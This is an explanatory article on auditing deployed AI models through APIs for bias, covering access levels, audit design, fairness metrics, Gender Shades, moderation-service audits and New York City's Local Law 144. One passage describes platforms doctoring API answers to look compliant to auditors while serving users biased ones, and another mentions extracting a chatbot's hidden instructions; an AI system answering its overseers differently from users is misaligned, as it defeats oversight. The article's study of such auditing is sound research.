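# API access in remote AI auditing and in standard bias tests

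## How an outsider audits a deployed model through an API

A remote audit is a systematic test of an AI model by someone who has no copy of it and reaches it over a network. The auditor sends the model inputs, records the outputs and compares them with a standard, such as equal treatment of men and women. Researchers, journalists and regulators use remote audits to look for bias in commercial systems whose owners keep their inner workings private.

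A deployed model is one that people or organisations already use. It usually runs on computers controlled by a *provider*, the company that operates the model and decides who may access it. One way to access it is through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a program send inputs to the model and receive outputs. An API suits software better than a chatbot's website, where a person types one question at a time. A recruiting system, for example, could send ten thousand résumés through an API overnight. Providers often offer several models this way, and each model service that a program can access is called an *endpoint*.

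AI audits only partly resemble financial audits. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa points out that a company under financial audit has to hand over its records, whereas AI audits typically proceed from the outside, without the company's consent or help. Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information, which somebody else has to act on.

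### Auditors and their access

Auditors differ in their relationship to the organisation they audit. An internal auditor works for the organisation. A contracted auditor is a separate firm that the organisation hires under an agreement that sets the scope of the work. An independent auditor has no such agreement; regulators, journalists, non-profits and university researchers are usually independent. This division follows Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, but the terms vary between papers. Cen and Alur use "external" for the hired firm, while Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use it for people with no contractual tie to the organisation, so an "external audit" may or may not be one the organisation paid for.

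*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) separates who the auditor is from how much the auditor can see. An outside certifier may receive internal documents, and a company's own staff may choose to test their product without inside information.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the main levels of access. To see how they differ, take a language model that reads a résumé and a job advertisement and answers "interview" or "reject".

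- With *black-box access*, also known as query access, the auditor can write résumés, submit them and read the verdicts, and nothing else.
- *Grey-box access* adds some internal information. The auditor might see that the model gave "interview" a probability of 0.51 for one applicant and 0.98 for another, although both received the same verdict.
- *White-box access* opens up the whole model: its weights (the numbers that training has set), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how the output would shift if those numbers changed). The auditor could search for an internal signal that tracks the applicant's sex and test whether it moves the verdict.
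- *Outside-the-box access* covers how people built the system and how they use it. Here the auditor might read the past hiring decisions that went into training, or the results of the provider's own bias tests.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and then inspecting every part. The levels of access to the model itself are nested, since anyone who has the weights can compute the probabilities. Outside-the-box access is separate, because an auditor could have every weight of the hiring model and still not know whose résumés it was trained on.

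Cen and Alur, who recommend black-box access, disagree less than it seems with Casper and colleagues, who call it insufficient in their title. Cen and Alur argue that query access is the *minimum*, because it gives evidence about the particular model in use. Training data alone cannot do this, because developers can train several models on the same data and end up with some that are fairer than others. Cen and Alur also accept that many audits need more than queries. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful, but object that auditors of the leading systems had mostly received little else, as far as the public knew in early 2024.

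### From housing tests to language models

In *AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, Head and Metaxa trace the method to activists who visited housing providers in the 1940s to see whether they treated people of colour equally. Later researchers replaced the visits with letters. In one well-known study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, varying the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

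In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed using this kind of experiment on internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. The airline tuned the display to favour its own flights, and its president told the US Congress that it had built the system for this reason. Regulators responded in 1984 by requiring such systems to disclose their ranking criteria.

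Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work for modern software. No programmer writes a line of code that reads "discriminate here", and harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm meets a particular set of data. They preferred to study what comes out, and they sketched five designs:

- a code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm;
- a survey of users, or a collection of what users saw;
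- a scraping audit, in which a script sends repeated queries, either through an API or by requesting web pages;
- a sock puppet audit, in which programs pose as users;
- a crowdsourced audit, in which researchers recruit people to do the same.

They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, largely because US computer-crime law made automated access risky. Most other researchers used different methods. Of the 62 algorithm audits that Bandy (2021) reviewed in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, 30 used direct scraping, 16 used crowdsourcing, 12 used sock puppets and 4 examined code.

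The move to platforms also changed the purpose of an audit. Early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. An algorithm audit usually targets one named company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected such companies to fight back.

They also considered scraping scientifically weak, because a researcher who only collects pages manipulates nothing, which makes it hard to say what caused any difference between them. This is much less of a problem when auditing a language model through an API. The auditor writes the entire input, including the name on the résumé, and can assign names at random, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did by post. Audits of language models now extend well beyond hiring. Metaxa's group checked thousands of chatbot answers about abortion against the law of each US state and found an average accuracy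 of about 78%, ranging from 44% for North Dakota to 99% for Vermont.

### What comes back, and what the auditor can set

What an auditor can measure depends first on what the API returns. Hiring models have five main kinds of output, and a given endpoint may offer only one or two.

| Output | Example from a hiring model | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "interview" | Compare how often each group gets the favourable answer |
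| Score | 74 out of 100 | Compare averages, and see how near each applicant is to the cut-off |
| Text | A paragraph assessing the candidate | Compare tone, content and refusals, after someone or something has coded them |
| Probabilities | 0.62 for "interview", 0.38 for "reject" | Detect a lean too slight to change the verdict |
| Embedding | A long list of numbers that represents the résumé | Measure which words or people the model places close together |

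Labels, scores and text are ordinary black-box outputs. Probabilities and embeddings count as grey-box information, and not all providers supply them. An auditor who sees only labels can miss a difference in scores. If women score five points lower than men on average but nearly everyone clears the cut-off, the two groups will pass at nearly the same rate. If an employer later raises the cut-off, a large gap in pass rates may appear.

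The auditor can also control some of the test conditions. Most APIs for language models accept a *system prompt*, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. An employer might use it to describe the job and the firm's priorities, so an auditor who leaves it blank may not be testing the conditions applicants face. Many APIs also let the auditor set the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) is. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Another setting, *top-p*, limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share. With some models, the auditor can also set how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The auditor chooses the model version by its identifier.

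In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) varied these settings on four models and two multiple-choice tests, one of social bias and one of everyday reasoning. Changing the temperature or top-p made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and test. Changing the amount of reasoning made a difference of 2.2 percentage points in one combination. This is reassuring for tests that score a choice among fixed answers, but it is weaker evidence about free text, where small changes in wording can alter how a candidate comes across.

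### The steps of a remote audit

An auditor should first define what would count as failure, fixing a property and a threshold before seeing any results. For example, "Does the model recommend men for interview at a rate more than five percentage points above the rate for women?" is specific enough to test, while "Is the hiring model sexist?" is too vague. Cen and Alur treat this as setting up a hypothesis test. They compare the starting assumption, say that the model is fair, to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The choice of threshold then determines how often the audit will wrongly find a fair model unfair, or an unfair model fair.

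The standard for judging a response also depends on how the chatbot is used. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that declines to answer a direct question. This is probably a fault in customer service, but it is what the designers wanted in a tutoring program whose instructions forbid giving away the answer.

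The auditor next assembles the *audit set*, the collection of inputs to send. Harvey and colleagues built one for Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to test whether it served speakers of different English dialects equally well. They started with example questions that Amazon had published and used a rule-based tool to rewrite each one in five dialects, including African American English and Indian English. They also made versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.

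Harvey and colleagues avoided ready-made text because the dataset used in earlier audits had a flaw. It paired tweets in African American English with versions that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English, and the crowdworkers had often changed more than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues searched the pairs for common swear words and found more in the original than in the rewrite over 10% of the time. A model that responded worse to the originals might therefore have been responding to the swearing rather than the dialect.

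The auditor then fixes and records the endpoint, version and settings. An identifier with a date, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", normally refers to one snapshot of a model, while one with "latest", such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", refers to whatever the provider is serving at the moment. The study by Wang and colleagues used both of these identifiers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that providers make many updates silently, so even a specific name does not guarantee that the model stays the same.

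A script can do most of the work of sending the queries, but their order matters. If all the men's résumés go out on Monday and all the women's on Thursday, any change in results caused by a model update on Wednesday will look like sex bias. Mixing the groups is safer. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared APIs with websites, so they waited until every session was ready, then sent each prompt to all of them within seconds. Each query should also start a new conversation, so that one applicant's résumé does not affect the model's response to the next.

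An auditor repeats queries when the model's outputs vary. Wang and colleagues ran every item five times. Through the API, two runs of the same item matched on whether the answer was correct 96.9% of the time on average, so a single run would have estimated the average fairly well but been unreliable for some individual items. Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus gave the same response whenever they repeated a prompt, so they did not include repeats in their audit.

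The auditor then has to parse the language model's replies, which means turning text into something countable. A model that should answer "interview" or "reject" may write three paragraphs, answer "maybe", or refuse to judge the candidate. Wang and colleagues used pattern-matching rules, with a small language model as a backup, and extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies. They then checked 1,280 items by hand, mostly ones the software had marked as wrong or unreadable, and agreed with the software on 98.7%.

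Refusals should have their own column in the results, because discarding them can hide unequal treatment. If the model refuses to assess 2% of men and 10% of women, for example, an auditor who compares only the remaining verdicts may report equal treatment.

With the answers coded, the auditor can compute the measure and its uncertainty. Say the audit set holds 2,000 résumés, and the auditor has put men's names on a random half and women's names on the rest. The model recommends 42% of the men and 38% of the women. The gap is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

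$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{1000}+\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. This audit can't rule out a gap of zero, and it can't rule out one above the five-point threshold either. An auditor who reported only the 4 points would be hiding that. Repeats do not help as much as one might hope, because five answers about one résumé are not answers about five résumés. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by treating the item, and not the individual reply, as the unit when they calculated uncertainty in agreement between runs.

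Last, the auditor logs every input exactly as sent, every raw reply, the model identifier, the settings, the time, and any errors. If the provider later changes or withdraws the model, nobody can rerun the audit, and the logs are all that is left to check. The logs also help the auditor defend the audit's methods. Diakopoulos observes that the harder those methods are to attack, the less room a company has to dispute what the audit means for its responsibility.

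### Driving the website by script

The main alternative to an API is to automate the product's website. A program opens a browser, types the prompt and copies the reply. If the program also poses as a particular kind of user, with a matching account and history, this is the sock puppet audit that Sandvig and colleagues described.

Auditing a chatbot through its website comes closer to what users see, because the website may add hidden instructions, filters and web search to the underlying model. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher through APIs than through the matching websites. Auditors may also have no API to use. Harvey and colleagues had none for Rufus, so they typed their prompts into Amazon's mobile app by hand. They also discuss building a copy of a chatbot by extracting its hidden instructions and giving them to the same base model through an API. This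 requires knowing which base model the product uses.

Querying a model through its website is slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries in any three hours, and paused for two hours whenever a site told them to slow down. The six general-ability tests they wanted to run contain 28,659 questions. At that pace a single pass would take about 24 days, and they wanted five passes, so they used a condensed set of 858 questions instead. The scripts that send the queries are also fragile. According to *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023), auditors have to tailor each script to a particular site and make it behave enough like a person to get past bot detection. A provider's terms may forbid scripts altogether. And a script can collect only what the page displays, which rarely includes a score or a probability.

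A weakness of auditing through an API is that the provider may know who is asking. The results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice only if the provider answers the auditor as it answers everyone else. Cen and Alur omit this condition when they list the match as an advantage of black-box audits, which makes their claim too strong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a scenario in which a regulator queries a platform through an official API, and the platform doctors its answers to look compliant while giving ordinary users biased ones.

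Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose scraping the website as well and comparing it with the API. How well this works depends on how closely the two sources correspond. If the regulator can check every API answer against the website, it can catch a false one, but with enough queries it could also have done the whole audit from the website. If the website reveals nothing about the API's answers, the platform can cheat without any risk of detection. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between, and for these they suggest splitting the query budget between the API, for the audit itself, and the website, as a check. Harvey and colleagues similarly advise anyone who audits a copy of a chatbot to put a few of the same prompts to the real one by hand and see whether the answers match.

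## Comparing selection rates and error rates between groups

After collecting a model's outputs, an auditor compares them between groups of people. There are several standard ways to do this, and a model can look fair by one and unfair by another. All of them require the model's verdicts and each person's group, and some also require a *ground-truth label* for each input, which is the correct answer the auditor uses to score the model.

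An invented example shows how the measures differ. A hiring model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 400 in each group are qualified for the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Selected by the model | 300 | 240 |
| Selected and qualified | 280 | 200 |
| Selected but not qualified | 20 | 40 |

### Selection rates

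The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of receiving the favourable output. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group that the model selects, the gap is

$$p_A - p_B = \frac{300}{1000} - \frac{240}{1000} = 0.06$$

or 6 percentage points. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, pass a model if its gap on the audit set is within the auditor's chosen tolerance.

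The *impact ratio* uses the same two rates but divides one group's rate by that of the most-selected group:

$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} = \frac{0.24}{0.30} = 0.80$$

New York City's bias audit rule for hiring tools uses this ratio. The ratio can make a disparity look larger or smaller than the gap does. A model that selects 90% of one group and 84% of the other also has a gap of 6 points, but its ratio is 0.93. If it selects 3% and 2.4%, the ratio is 0.80 again, although the gap is only 0.6 points.

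Both measures require only the API's verdict on each applicant and the group the applicant belongs to. The auditor can easily know the group after inventing the résumés and choosing the names. Nobody has to decide who deserved the job, so the measures are easy to compute, but they can't show whether the model picked the right people.

### Error rates

To find that out, the auditor needs to know who is qualified. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. A model satisfies *equalized odds* if both rates are the same in every group:

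$$\mathrm{TPR}_A = \mathrm{TPR}_B \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{FPR}_A = \mathrm{FPR}_B$$

The hiring model fails on both counts:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_A = \frac{280}{400} = 70\%, \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_B = \frac{200}{400} = 50\%$$

$$\mathrm{FPR}_A = \frac{20}{600} \approx 3.3\%, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_B = \frac{40}{600} \approx 6.7\%$$

A qualified applicant has a 70% chance of selection in group A but only 50% in group B. The 6-point gap in overall selection rates understates this difference because the model also selects more unqualified applicants from group B than from group A. Selecting fewer qualified applicants from group B adds 8 points to the gap, and selecting more unqualified ones reduces it by 2.

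The employer could close the gap in selection rates without selecting any more qualified applicants. If the model selected 60 more unqualified people from group B, both selection rates would be 30% and the impact ratio would be 1. Group B's true-positive rate would stay at 50%, and its false-positive rate would rise to 16.7%.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose only 200 applicants in group B were qualified, and the model selected 70% of the qualified and 5% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. It would satisfy equalized odds exactly but select 31% of group A and 18% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.58. Whether that counts as bias depends on why fewer people in group B are qualified and whether "qualified" is a fair label, neither of which can be determined from these measures.

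### Scores

Scores allow two further comparisons.

A model has *calibration by group* if a given score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to:

$$\Pr(\text{qualified} \mid \text{score} = s, A) = \Pr(\text{qualified} \mid \text{score} = s, B) \quad \text{for every } s$$

An auditor takes applicants with similar scores, such as 70 to 80, and checks what share of each group is qualified. If 75% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified, the model is overrating group B at that level. The nearest equivalent with verdicts alone is the share of selected applicants who are qualified, which in the example is 93% for group A and 83% for group B.

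A stricter form of calibration requires the score to match the real frequency, so that 70% of people who score 0.7 are qualified. Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, does not meet this standard. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the scores therefore do not reflect how common toxic comments are in any real setting. An auditor could still test whether a score of 0.7 means the same thing for comments about different groups.

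The other comparison concerns ranking. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The gap between groups is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \mathrm{AUC}_A - \mathrm{AUC}_B$$

where the auditor computes each AUC from one group's members only. AUC does not depend on a cut-off, which is useful when an API's customers each choose their own. But for the same reason, the AUC gap can miss a serious problem. If the model took 20 points off the score of everyone in group B, the order within group B would not change, so neither would the AUC gap. Yet far fewer people from group B would clear any cut-off that applied to both groups.

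| Measure | What the API must return | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | Verdict | Group membership |
| Impact ratio | Verdict | Group membership |
| Equalized odds | Verdict | Group membership and ground-truth labels |
| Calibration by group | Score | Group membership and ground-truth labels |
| AUC gap | Score | Group membership and ground-truth labels |

With an API that returns scores, an auditor can compute all five measures, because the auditor can apply a cut-off to turn scores into verdicts. If the API returns only verdicts, the auditor can compute just the first three, and only at the provider's cut-off.

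The formulas depend on the model only through its outputs, not its weights, activations or gradients, so an auditor with white-box access would compute the same numbers from the same audit set. For the AUC gap, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) assume in *Audit Me If You Can* that the auditor has only black-box access to the model but does have ground-truth labels and group attributes, although the labels are often harder to get than the access.

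### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In 2017, it tested APIs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It had to compare error rates, because selection rates would have made no sense for a task where a perfect classifier labels every woman "female" and no man "female".

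Most of Buolamwini and Gebru's work went into the test data. They examined two existing collections of faces and found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first collection, so a model could misclassify most of them and still have high average accuracy.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and the photographs were public. Three people labelled each face for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type using a standard six-point scale. The researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". The gender labels were binary, like the services' outputs, and recorded how the annotators perceived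 each person from names, titles and photographs.

With these labels, they could work out how often each service was wrong about each subgroup:

| Service, 2017 | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall error rates hide most of the differences between groups, as do comparisons by gender or skin type alone. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so its higher error rate on darker skin came almost entirely from errors on women.

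The photographs were one possible explanation for the disparity, since those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors in the South African set were on darker-skinned women. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole disparity, but this check doesn't identify the cause, and the companies had not said what data they trained on.

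In Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, the Microsoft and Face++ APIs returned only a gender label. IBM's also returned a confidence value, which was close to 1 for lighter faces and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women. None of the three let customers move the cut-off between "male" and "female", so the researchers could not test whether a different cut-off would have made the results more equal across groups.

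They sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The difference in error rates between the best-served and worst-served subgroups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

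Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's about 22.5%, and neither made any errors on lighter men. Using these two as a control group gives only weak evidence that being named caused the other companies to improve, because nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too. The better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

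The error rates were also disputed. IBM reported 3.5% for darker women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its model was more than 99% confident. Dropping the uncertain cases removes many of the mistakes, and the 2017 confidence values suggest that it removes more of them for darker women than for anyone else. Raji and Buolamwini also excluded any photograph in which a service failed to find a face, so their error rates would not show whether a service missed darker faces more often.

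Results on this test improved, but the industry had not solved the problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms, many of them on the different task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found false-positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM closed its face recognition API in 2020.

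### Content-moderation services

Online platforms use APIs to decide which comments to hide or send to a human moderator. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five of them: Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. Perspective accepted only one query per second, and the most demanding part of the audit required querying it continuously for two weeks.

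Moderation has two kinds of error, and both can affect some groups more than others. *Over-moderation* means flagging harmless comments, which produces a high false-positive rate. *Under-moderation* means letting hateful comments through, which produces a high false-negative rate (1 minus the true-positive rate). The group is usually the people a comment is about, not the person who wrote it.

Hartmann and colleagues used comments from four public datasets, each already labeled as hateful or not, and compared results for eight groups. They also had to decide what counted as a flag, because the services return scores for different categories. Google's list includes "Religion & belief" and "Health" alongside "Toxic" and "Derogatory". For each service, they used the categories that best matched each dataset's labels.

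The services differed widely in how they balanced flagging harmless comments against missing hateful ones. On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, Google flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments and missed 1.8% of the hateful ones, while Perspective flagged 3.3% and missed 20.9%. All the services were worse at detecting *implicit* hate speech, which insults a group without slurs or threats. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of such statements, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

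Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was nevertheless 0.83, meaning that it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones. But most of the hateful statements still scored below the cut-off. A platform worried about this kind of speech could catch more of it by lowering the cut-off, though this would also produce more false alarms. An auditor who saw only verdicts could not have known this.

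Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using *pinned AUC*, which is the AUC of a mixture of comments about one group and an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. This can detect the problem that the ordinary AUC gap misses. If a service gives every comment about Muslims a higher score, some harmless comments about Muslims will outrank hateful comments about other people, and the pinned AUC will fall. On ToxiGen, Google's pinned AUC was 0.49 for comments about Jewish people and 0.41 for comments about disabled people, which is no better than guessing. Perspective's was above 0.8 for both. Google flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of those flags were wrong.

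The audit found over-moderation of comments about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people across the five services. The services also tended to flag *counter-speech*, in which someone quotes or answers a hateful remark to oppose it, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. Under-moderation was worst for implicit hate against disabled and LGBTQIA+ people. Hate speech against Asian and Latinx people also went unflagged more often, especially at Microsoft.

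LGBTQIA+ people are on both lists, probably because the services rely heavily on particular words. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences, such as "gay" for "straight", the words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the average hate score at all five services. They also hid words in misclassified comments and measured how the score changed. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false alarms on ToxiGen, 26 named a group. A service that reacts to the word "gay" will flag a harmless comment that contains it and pass a hateful one that doesn't. These errors can cancel out in the selection rate. If half the comments about a group are hateful and the service flags half of all comments about that group, the selection rate matches the share of hateful comments even if every flagged comment is harmless.

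All of these experiments used only inputs and scores, including the one that traced errors to particular words. But Hartmann and colleagues also needed labels to tell false alarms from correct flags, and some of the labels were wrong. They reviewed about 2,000 of the apparent errors by hand. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of the apparent false alarms to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the apparent misses to be harmless. They were unsure about many others. Differences of a few points between services may therefore come from the labels, although Google's 58.4% is far too high for labeling errors to explain.

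The mix of comments also matters, because half the comments in each dataset were hateful, far more than on most platforms. Error rates can carry over from a balanced test set to a real platform if the comments are similar, but the share of flags that are correct cannot, because it depends on how common hateful comments are. Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments, 2% of them hateful, and Perspective makes errors at the rates it did on Civil Comments. It would catch about 1,580 hateful comments and flag about 3,230 harmless ones, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong, compared with only about 4% in the test data.

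According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, which will make some of these results impossible to check. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* releases Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will still be able to study how it scored those texts, but not how it would have scored new ones.

Platforms are replacing such services with language models that read a written policy and apply it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight of these systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities that the slurs target judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, and their judgments served as the ground truth. The systems agreed little with these annotators, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.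 They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every system scored below zero. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use in the set, though its developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The exact figures are uncertain because the set had only 100 posts per slur.

Chance and Chang also added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed uses it recognised with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that were correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its violation scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to this general drop, not to a better reading of the posts, and warn that the model became more likely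 to miss real abuse.

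## Testing with queries or with records of past decisions

An auditor can compute a selection rate by writing an audit set, sending it through the API and counting the favourable answers. The auditor can also obtain a log of decisions the model has already made about real people and count the favourable ones. Both methods use the same formula, but their results can differ even when neither contains a mistake.

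Suppose a hiring model passes 60% of senior applicants and 20% of junior ones, whatever their group. In the employer's real pool, half of group A and a quarter of group B are senior. The pass rates in the log are

$$\text{A: } 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.40, \qquad \text{B: } 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.30$$

which is a gap of 10 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor who has never seen the pool might write an audit set that is half senior in both groups. Both groups would then pass at 40%, and the audit would show no gap.

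The audit set shows that the model does not treat equally senior applicants differently because of their group, while the log shows that group B's real applicants get through less often.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the model passes only 50% of senior and 10% of junior applicants from group B, a lower rate at each level than for group A. If three quarters of group B's applicants are senior, the model still passes 40% of the group. The log then shows no gap between the groups, although a balanced audit set shows a 10-point gap.

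An auditor who knows how many applicants in each group are senior can convert one figure into the other by measuring the pass rate at each level through the API and weighting the results by the actual mix of levels in each group. In the first example, this gives 40% and 30% without any real records. But a résumé contains much more than seniority, and the auditor has to know which characteristics affect the verdict and how common they are in each group.

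### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known legal requirement for bias audits of hiring tools, relies mainly on records. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The law covers tools whose output replaces human judgment, overrules it, or counts for more than any other factor.

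The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor of a tool that selects people to report each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The scoring rate can fail to reflect how an employer uses the scores. If only the top tenth of applicants get interviews, two groups with equal scoring rates could still have very different chances of getting one.

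The auditor must use *historical data*, meaning data collected while employers used the tool on real candidates. Several employers may pool their data, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. The rule allows *test data*, meaning any other data, only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. An employer about to use a tool for the first time may therefore rely on test data.

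In the rule's main example, a vendor gives an auditor records from several employers, and the auditor divides the number of people selected in each group by the number who applied. This requires no queries to the tool, so a bias audit can meet the legal standard using only a spreadsheet, without API access.

However, the records often lack the applicant's sex or race, and Cen and Alur explain that the auditor is not allowed to infer them from names or other details. The auditor leaves applicants with missing data out of the calculations and reports how many there were. Cen and Alur point out that an employer with plenty of records could still need test data because it never asked applicants for their demographics. They also note that the rule doesn't explain how to judge statistical significance, and that making test data requires at least query access to the tool.

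Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% were unclear about the type. In at least one case, the applicants' scores in the test data came from a random-number function, so they gave no evidence about the tool.

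The historical data had problems too. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more applicants than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either all of them or none. In the rule's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, and there were 250 people of unknown sex or race. The same calculation puts the true ratio for Black applicants anywhere between

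$$\frac{170/(390+250)}{412/797} \approx 0.51 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(170+250)/(390+250)}{412/797} \approx 1.27$$

where 412 of 797 is the selection rate for white applicants, the most-selected group.

US agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline called the *four-fifths rule*. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8 even without accounting for missing data.

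Pooling makes the results harder to interpret. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 could post a pooled ratio of 0.9, and a reader usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from that employer. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different companies that shared many of the same figures, probably because the companies had posted the same analysis.

### Enforcement in 2026

The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three grounds for a complaint, none of which is a low impact ratio: the employer did not make sure the audit was done, did not post the results, or did not give the required notices.

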